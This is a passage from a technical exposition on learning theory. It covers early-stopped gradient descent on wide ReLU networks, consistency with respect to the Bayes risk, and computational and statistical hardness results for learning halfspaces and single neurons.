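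They give a sample size of about 1/ε² for all three cases, with d and R held fixed. This agrees with the theorem in the first two cases, but the third needs more examples. With an infinite radius, ρB is of order √t, so the generalisation error is of order √(t/N). Since the number of steps t is proportional to 1/ε, reducing this error to ε takes about 1/ε³ examples.

In a small experiment on MNIST handwritten digits, Ji and colleagues froze the random activation patterns of a very wide network and trained a linear predictor on them, stopping when R/√N reached about ½. The test error was about 0.01 for telling 1 from 5 and about 0.08 for telling 3 from 5. They take this as a sign that such bounds can be informative and can reflect how hard a task is. But R/√N leaves out the theorem's factor of d^(3/2), which is about 22,000 for images with 784 pixels, so the theorem as stated gives no useful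 bound for these tasks. The experiment also did not train the hidden layer.

### How the proof works

The proof replaces the network with a linear model and then shows that the replacement costs little.

1. **Copy the reference model into the network.** Ji and colleagues add a_j·U(w_j)/(ρ√m) to the j-th starting weight vector. If every unit keeps its activation pattern, this changes the network's output at x by the average of U(w_j)·x over all m units, counting the term as zero for units that are inactive at x. The average is a random sample of the reference model's score, and it becomes more accurate as m grows. The m small changes together have length at most R/ρ.
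2. **Show that the patterns hardly change.** At width 10⁸, with ρ = 0.1 and R = 4, the copy moves each weight vector by at most 0.004, while its starting length is about √d. Very few inputs cross a unit's boundary, so the output is nearly linear in the weights. Earlier proofs established this only at the training points. Ji and colleagues cover the set of possible inputs with tiny balls and obtain it for all inputs at once.
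3. **Compare gradient descent with the copy.** Let Z be the weights of the copy and η the step size. For a smooth convex loss, the average empirical risk over t steps exceeds that of Z by at most (distance from the start to Z)²/(2ηt). Substituting the distance R/ρ and the step size 4/ρ² gives R²/(8t), the optimisation error in the theorem. The temperature cancels.
4. **Move from the sample to new inputs.** A linear model on bounded inputs generalises according to the length of its weight vector, whatever the number of weights. The proof applies this fact to the linear version of the network and then returns to the real network on new inputs. As a result, the generalisation error depends on the distance from the start and only logarithmically on the width.

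Step 3 also explains why stopping early is natural. When the weights have moved twice as far from the start as Z is, they are at least as far from Z as they were at the beginning. The same inequality then implies that the average empirical risk so far is no higher than Z's. Gradient descent has therefore matched the reference model while the weights are still close enough to the start for the linear approximation to hold.

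This is the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a wide network behaves like a linear model on features determined by its random initial weights. The proof does not use feature learning, in which hidden units turn towards directions that matter for the labels. Ji and colleagues ask whether a similar theorem could cover longer training and establish an advantage over random features on a general class of problems.

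### Consistency

A learning rule is consistent if, for every distribution, its risk converges to the Bayes risk as the number of examples grows. Ji and colleagues derive a consistent rule from the third row of the table. Given N examples and a constant ξ between 0 and 1, the rule trains a network of width N^(40(1−ξ)/3) for N^(1−ξ)/8 steps, whatever the distribution. The logistic risk and the misclassification rate both converge to their Bayes risks, and the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones. With ξ = ½ and 1,000 examples, the network has 10²⁰ units and is trained for about four steps.

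Consistency does not give a rate, because for each fixed ε the proof uses a reference model whose R may be very large, and N must be large enough for that R.

Neural networks were already known to be consistent under other training procedures. In 1993 András Faragó and Gábor Lugosi proved this for a procedure that searches for the best weights, which is computationally intractable. For boosting, Tong Zhang and Bin Yu showed in 2005 that early stopping gives consistency, and Telgarsky proved in 2013 that boosting with the logistic loss is consistent for misclassification. Ji and colleagues proved consistency for plain gradient descent on a network that is not convex in its weights, and their proof also covers the predicted probabilities. Two papers that appeared soon afterwards in 2021 come close to this result. Dominic Richards and Ilja Kuzborskij bound the expected excess risk by the distance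 the weights move, but they do not show that the bound tends to zero for every distribution. Alina Braun and collaborators assume a condition on the frequencies that make up the true probability function.

### Why not train to zero error

The theorem's bound can grow without limit if training continues on noisy data. The proof breaks down far from the starting weights, but there is also a statistical reason to stop. For one-dimensional inputs, Ji and colleagues study every rule that fits all the training labels and, between two neighbouring points with the same label, predicts that label. They prove that on noisy data, the misclassification rate of every such rule exceeds the Bayes risk by at least a fixed amount, however many examples there are.

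For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let each label be +1 with probability 0.9. Always predicting +1 is wrong 10% of the time. Two neighbouring training points both have the label −1 with probability 1%, so such gaps cover about 1% of the interval. In these gaps the rule predicts −1 and is wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, which adds 0.8 percentage points to its error rate. More data make the gaps shorter but also more numerous, so they still cover about 1% of the interval. Copying the label of the nearest training point is wrong 18% of the time. Taking a majority vote among roughly ln N nearest neighbours smooths out the noise and is consistent.

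Ji and colleagues do not prove that trained networks behave like these rules, and the result is limited to one dimension. Some rules that fit noisy labels exactly do better as the dimension grows.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, show a similar effect in high dimensions for a simpler model. The inputs are Gaussian, the probability of a +1 label is the logistic function of a linear score, and there are at least as many dimensions as examples. Some linear score therefore classifies every training example correctly, including those with noisy labels, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights. The predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, the logistic risk tends to infinity, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. If gradient descent is stopped at a well-chosen time, the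 excess logistic risk tends to zero for every such problem.

Early stopping also helps the misclassification rate, which does not depend on the size of the weights. For some of these problems, in which only a few directions affect the label and the dimension grows slightly faster than N, every linear classifier that fits the training data has excess error of at least order 1/√(ln N). Increasing N from a million to a trillion lowers 1/√(ln N) only from 0.27 to 0.19. On these problems, early-stopped gradient descent reaches a small excess error with polynomially many examples.

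The stopping time in these theorems depends on the true weights, so the guarantees apply to gradient descent with a well-tuned stopping time, not to a complete algorithm. Wu and colleagues also compare early stopping with the common practice of penalizing the squared length of the weights. When the stopping time and penalty strength are matched, the two methods' weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most 3.4.

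If the label probabilities are not a logistic function of a linear score, their first bound still holds for the logistic risk relative to the best linear score. The guarantees for calibration and misclassification no longer follow, as we would expect from the example of four points on a line.

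## What the Bayes-risk comparison escapes and what it does not

The early-stopping theorem by Ji and colleagues allows any inputs of bounded length and any labels. In the same setting, the XOR and lattice assumptions each imply that no efficient learner does much better than guessing, even when some halfspace fits almost perfectly. The two results are compatible because the theorem lets the running time grow with the complexity of the distribution, while the hardness results rule out a single polynomial bound on running time for all distributions.

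### A Bayes-risk learner is also an agnostic learner

A predictor within ε of the Bayes risk has risk at most OPT + ε for every class. A learner that found such a predictor for every distribution in time polynomial in d and 1/ε would therefore be an efficient agnostic learner for halfspaces, which either assumption rules out. This holds even if the learner outputs a large network, because those hardness theorems cover improper learners.

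Training on the logistic loss does not avoid this argument. By the calibration inequality, an excess logistic risk of ε²/2 guarantees an excess misclassification risk of at most ε. For example, a learner within 0.005 of the Bayes logistic risk would be within 0.1 of the lowest possible error rate. A running time polynomial in 1/ε remains polynomial when ε is replaced by ε²/2.

Any correct theorem about reaching the Bayes risk must therefore have a resource bound that is superpolynomial on some distributions. In the theorem of Ji and colleagues, width, training steps and sample size are all polynomial in R, d and 1/ε, where R is the largest weight length in the reference model. So on the hard distributions, every reference model close to the Bayes risk must have an R larger than any polynomial in d.

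For a fixed R, the theorem gives an agnostic guarantee that the network's logistic risk is close to that of the best reference model with weights of length at most R, even if that model's risk is far from the Bayes risk. This version of agnostic learning is tractable because the reference model's score is linear in its weights and the logistic loss is convex. The comparison with the Bayes risk comes from letting R grow until the reference class fits the distribution.

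### Square-wave labels

The square wave from the Learning with Errors (LWE) reduction illustrates how large R can be. Its Bayes risk is zero, but Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that, if LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell its labels from coin tosses.

Here the Bayes benchmark makes the task harder. With bands 0.1 wide, the best halfspace errs 48% of the time, so an agnostic learner with ε = 0.1 may err up to 58% of the time, and random guessing is enough. The Bayes risk is zero, so a learner that must come within 0.1 of it may err at most 10% of the time. On Gaussian inputs, agnostic learning of halfspaces takes polynomial time for any fixed ε, but getting close to the Bayes risk does not.

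We can estimate R directly for d = 100 and a secret vector s of length 10. The reference model averages terms U(v)·x, each with a gate that is open only where v·x ≥ 0, so its correlation with the labels is at most R times the average response of one gate to the wave. When the angle between v and s is θ, the gate's response shrinks like e^(−493·sin²θ), because the wave oscillates many times within the half-space where the gate is open. In 100 dimensions almost every v is nearly perpendicular to s, and the average response is about 10⁻⁷⁰.

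The logistic risk of any score f is at least ln 2 − ½E[y·f(x)], since the loss lies above its tangent line at zero. Lowering the risk from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.59 therefore requires a correlation of at least 0.2, and so an R above 10⁶⁹. The theorem requires inputs of length at most 1. Cutting off the longest inputs and rescaling the rest lowers the exponent, but it stays above 40. With any realistic sample, the theorem guarantees only about the same risk as always outputting zero.

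### When the class contains the Bayes predictor

Learning can be hard even when the class contains the best possible predictor, so hardness does not require a mismatch like the one between a halfspace and a wave. We have seen this for networks with two hidden layers and clean labels, and for networks with one hidden layer and a little random noise. It also happens for a single halfspace.

Massart noise flips a halfspace's label at input x with an unknown probability η(x), which may vary between inputs but never exceeds a bound η below one half. For example, human annotators mislabel ambiguous items more often than clear ones. The halfspace's label is still the more likely one at every input, so the halfspace is the Bayes classifier. OPT and the Bayes risk both equal the average of η(x).

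If η(x) is the same everywhere, efficient algorithms from the 1990s reach OPT + ε. When η(x) varies up to a bound η, *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) reports that until recently nobody knew of an efficient algorithm that achieved even 49% error for η = 1%. A 2019 algorithm then achieved error η + ε. This is the best possible when every label flips with probability η, but it can be far from OPT. If labels flip with probability 10% on one input in a thousand and never elsewhere, OPT is 0.01%, but the algorithm guarantees only about 10% error.

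Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that this gap is unavoidable on arbitrary inputs if LWE is hard in the strong sense used for Gaussian inputs. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, achieves an error below a constant times η, even when OPT is almost as small as an inverse polynomial in the dimension. The result cannot extend to much smaller OPT, because a learner could then draw enough examples to find a good halfspace without seeing a wrong label.

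The proof turns LWE examples into labelled points by rejection sampling. Each LWE example is a random point x in a unit cube, paired with the number s·x modulo 1 plus a little noise.

1. Choose a small spacing b and keep only examples whose attached number is close to a chosen value.
2. For each one, draw a Gaussian vector x′ whose coordinates match those of b·x modulo b. If the numbers came from s, then x′ lies close to one of a set of evenly spaced parallel sheets perpendicular to s. If they were random, x′ is an ordinary Gaussian vector.
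3. Use different chosen values for positive and negative labels. Near the origin the two sets of sheets do not overlap, so the position determines the label. Far out they overlap, but a positive label is always more likely.

If the numbers come from LWE, a low-degree polynomial along s gives the more likely label everywhere, and using products of coordinates as features turns it into a halfspace, as in Daniely's proof. If the numbers are random, the labels are independent of the inputs. Negative labels have frequency of order η, so no predictor then does much better than always answering +1, which is why the barrier is at η rather than one half.

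The noise in LWE blurs the edges of the sheets, which creates thin regions where both labels are equally likely. Massart noise does not allow this, so Diakonikolas and colleagues remove the negative examples in small intervals around these regions.

Arbitrary label noise can limit efficient learners to doing little better than guessing. An error of about η improves on that, but efficient learners still cannot achieve the Bayes risk.

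### Single neurons with bounded noise

For real-valued units, *Massart noise* similarly means that the label at each input equals the unit's output with probability at least 1 − η, and otherwise an adversary may replace it with anything. In *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient SQ algorithm learns a single ReLU to within a constant factor of OPT under this noise, on arbitrary inputs with η = 1/3. To get the squared error below a fixed inverse power of log d, an SQ algorithm needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance finer than any inverse polynomial. This holds even when OPT is as small as 2^(−(log d)^c) for some constant c between 0 and 1.

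Under squared loss, the unit need not be the Bayes predictor. If the unit outputs 1 and the adversary replaces a third of those labels with 0, the Bayes predictor outputs the average label, 2/3. Hardness still holds for the Bayes benchmark because the Bayes risk is at most OPT. When OPT is nearly zero, so is the Bayes risk, and no efficient SQ algorithm achieves a loss close to either.

The hard examples use bit strings, and the label depends mainly on whether the number of 1s among a hidden set of positions is divisible by a fixed number. An SQ algorithm cannot easily detect this because the averages are almost the same as for random strings. For example, the number of 1s in a string of 100 random bits has mean 50 and variance 25. Keeping only the strings where that number is a multiple of four leaves the mean unchanged and the variance the same to ten decimal places. The same construction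 covers halfspaces with weights of only +1 or −1 on bit strings, so the difficulty does not come from extreme weights.

An earlier algorithm learns ReLUs efficiently under Massart noise if the inputs are not too concentrated near any hyperplane. GLMtron's guarantee does not apply because it requires noise that averages to zero at each input, while under Massart noise an adversary chooses the direction of the errors.

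### A single ReLU and random features

The early-stopping theorem can also require large resources on problems that other algorithms solve easily. Its proof keeps the network close to a linear model on random features, and Yehudai and Shamir (2019) showed in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* that such models cannot efficiently represent a single ReLU to high accuracy.

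Their learner combines r functions, drawn in advance without knowledge of the target, and can choose only the coefficients. The inputs are Gaussian. They prove that there is a ReLU with a weight vector of length d³, and a threshold of size at most 6d⁴ + 1, for which a mean squared error of 1/50 requires

r × (largest coefficient) ≥ e^(c·d)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must be exponential in d.

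The proof again uses a wave, here a triangle wave along a random direction. On average, its correlation with any fixed function is exponentially small, and so is its correlation with each feature drawn in advance. On the relevant interval, the wave equals a constant plus a weighted sum of 6d² + 1 ReLUs, with weights of size at most 2. If random features with small coefficients could approximate each of those ReLUs accurately, the weighted sum of the approximations would approximate the wave, which the small correlations rule out. So random features with small coefficients must fail to approximate at least one of the ReLUs.

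Yehudai and Shamir's result covers features that equal x_j when w·x ≥ 0 and zero otherwise, which are the features in the reference model of Ji and colleagues. A network of width m that imitates the reference model uses m·d of these features with coefficients of at most R/m, so the number of features times the largest coefficient is at most d·R. The result therefore gives a lower bound on R of e^(c·d)/(200d⁵), which does not depend on the network's width.

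However, the bound applies only when the required accuracy is very high. With d = 100, the proof sums about 60,000 approximations, so each must be extremely precise. If the weight vector is rescaled to length 1, the bound applies only to root-mean-square errors below about 1/(50d³), which is 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the true log-odds of the label follow such a ReLU, an error of δ in the score raises the logistic risk by at most δ²/8, which is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ here and too small to matter for classification.

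Although longer weight vectors make the required precision less extreme, replacing a score of 1,000 with 20 barely changes the logistic loss but greatly changes the squared error. So while the theorem shows that fixed random features are a poor explanation of why networks can learn a ReLU accurately, it does not show that R must be exponential for a classification problem governed by one ReLU.

Yehudai and Shamir also prove a positive result that illustrates the same point about accuracy. Stochastic gradient descent on a wide network with a smooth activation competes with polynomials of degree k, with width growing roughly as d^(12k²). This is polynomial in d for a fixed degree, but the exponent is already 48 for k = 2. Low accuracy requires only a low degree, but the required width rises steeply as the accuracy improves.

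Other algorithms avoid this limitation because they adapt the unit's direction to the data. Yehudai and Shamir note that proofs for gradient methods usually omit the threshold, though they don't expect it to be a real obstacle. Guo and Vijayaraghavan's constant-factor algorithm handles thresholds, so with clean labels it learns the unit to any accuracy.

### No rate holds for every distribution

The obstacles so far concern computation, but competing with the Bayes risk is also statistically harder, even for a learner with unlimited computing time. About d/ε² examples are enough to get within ε of the best halfspace's error on every distribution, whereas no fixed number of examples is enough to get within ε of the Bayes risk on every distribution.

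Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, each with a label fixed in advance by a coin toss. The Bayes risk is zero. A learner with 10,000 examples has seen at most 1% of the inputs and can only guess on the rest, so its expected error is at least 49.5%. Enlarging the set of inputs brings the error as close to 50% as we like. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states the general result, a form of the "no free lunch" theorem: for every sample size and learning rule, there is a distribution with zero Bayes risk on which the rule does almost no better than guessing.

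In this example the bad distribution depends on the sample size, and a million-input problem becomes easy with enough data. Devroye (1982) proved a stronger result, in which one distribution is fixed for all sample sizes, in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*. For any rule and any sequence of numbers shrinking to zero, some distribution keeps the rule's excess error above that sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. The sequence could be 1/ln ln N, which is still about 0.3 at a trillion examples. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) describe this behavior as an arbitrarily slow rate of convergence to the Bayes risk.

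Consistent rules still exist, as Charles Stone proved in 1977, because consistency doesn't require any particular rate of convergence. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) points out that they cannot have a guaranteed rate when the target may be any measurable function, so adding a rate to the consistency theorem of Ji and colleagues would require further assumptions. The excess over the Bayes risk is the sum of the error from limited data and the error from approximating the true function. If the class is small enough, the error from limited data has bounds that hold for every distribution, but the approximation error does not.

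*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) determines, for each class of binary classifiers with at least two members, how fast the excess over OPT can shrink when the constants may depend on the distribution. The rate is either exponentially fast, almost exponentially fast, faster than 1/√N, or arbitrarily slow. Halfspaces belong to the third group because they can label only a limited number of points in every possible way. Classifiers from ReLU networks of unlimited width, the benchmark that Ji and colleagues chose for its generality, belong to the last group because they can label any finite set of points in every way.

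### The case for the Bayes benchmark

Hanneke and Moran's analysis also gives a reason to favour the Bayes risk. If the class does not contain the Bayes classifier, a consistent rule will eventually have an error below OPT. They treat these distributions as rather easy and use a consistent rule for them. In the noisy XOR example, a rule that remembers the most common label at each of the four inputs soon beats the best halfspace. When computing time is unlimited, a mismatch between the class and the data makes the agnostic goal easier.

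An agnostic learner may stop at OPT even when, as in that example, a better predictor is easy to find. This matters for neural networks because practitioners don't want the best predictor of a fixed small size, and often train a larger network when results are poor. A predictor with near-Bayes logistic risk also gives accurate probabilities.

An agnostic hardness theorem needs only one family of bad distributions, which can be constructed so that the labels look random to every efficient algorithm. The bound from Ji and colleagues depends on R, applies to each distribution separately, and is small when the conditional probability is simple. However, nobody knows R for a real problem before training. R also measures simplicity for random features, which may differ from simplicity for a trained network.

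### Multiplying the misfit but not the noise

It is possible to combine the two benchmarks. Under squared loss, a constant-factor guarantee multiplies both parts of OPT = V + A, the label noise V and the misfit A. Zheng instead bounds the learner's risk by

V + F·A + ε, with F = C·k³·log^(9/2)(2k/ε),

where C is a constant. The target class consists of positive sums of k ReLUs without thresholds, with output weights that add up to at most 1, on Gaussian inputs with arbitrary labels. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and does not need to know V or A.

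The learner comes within ε of the Bayes risk when the conditional mean lies in the class, and the guarantee worsens in proportion to the misfit when it does not. Suppose V = 0.2 and A = 0.01, so OPT = 0.21. The table leaves out ε.

| Factor F | V + F·A | F·OPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 10.50 |

Every function in the class has a mean square of at most ½, so always predicting zero has a risk of at most 0.86 here. When F = 10, the bound F·OPT exceeds 0.86, but V + F·A is still useful.

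The noise needs no factor because it averages to zero at every input. Zheng's algorithm uses averages of the label times a function of the input. Random noise makes these averages less precise, which more data can correct, but misfit shifts them by an amount that more data does not remove.

The same observation tightens the earlier bound for one ReLU without a threshold on Gaussian inputs. In that calculation, the labels' effect on the surrogate's gradient was at most √OPT times the distance to the best weights. On average, only the misfit contributes to this effect, so √A can replace √OPT. The bound then improves from 5.8·OPT to V + 5.8·A, or from 1.22 to 0.26 for the numbers above.

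Zheng's factor is much larger. For k = 2 and ε = 0.01 it is about 25,000 even if C = 1, so the guarantee beats always predicting zero only if A is below about 0.00002. The label noise V can still be 0.2 or more, whereas a guarantee of F·OPT with this factor would beat predicting zero only if V were tiny too.

A guarantee of V + F·A + ε with constant F implies an ordinary constant-factor guarantee, because V + F·A is at most F·OPT when F is at least 1. The XOR assumption already rules that out for a single ReLU on arbitrary inputs. On Gaussian inputs, the restriction to positive weights without thresholds matters. The hard networks of Li and colleagues have one hidden layer, thresholds and output weights of both signs, and the conditional mean of the labels lies in the class, so A is zero. If the lattice assumption holds, no efficient learner can guarantee V + F·A + ε for such networks, however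 large F is.
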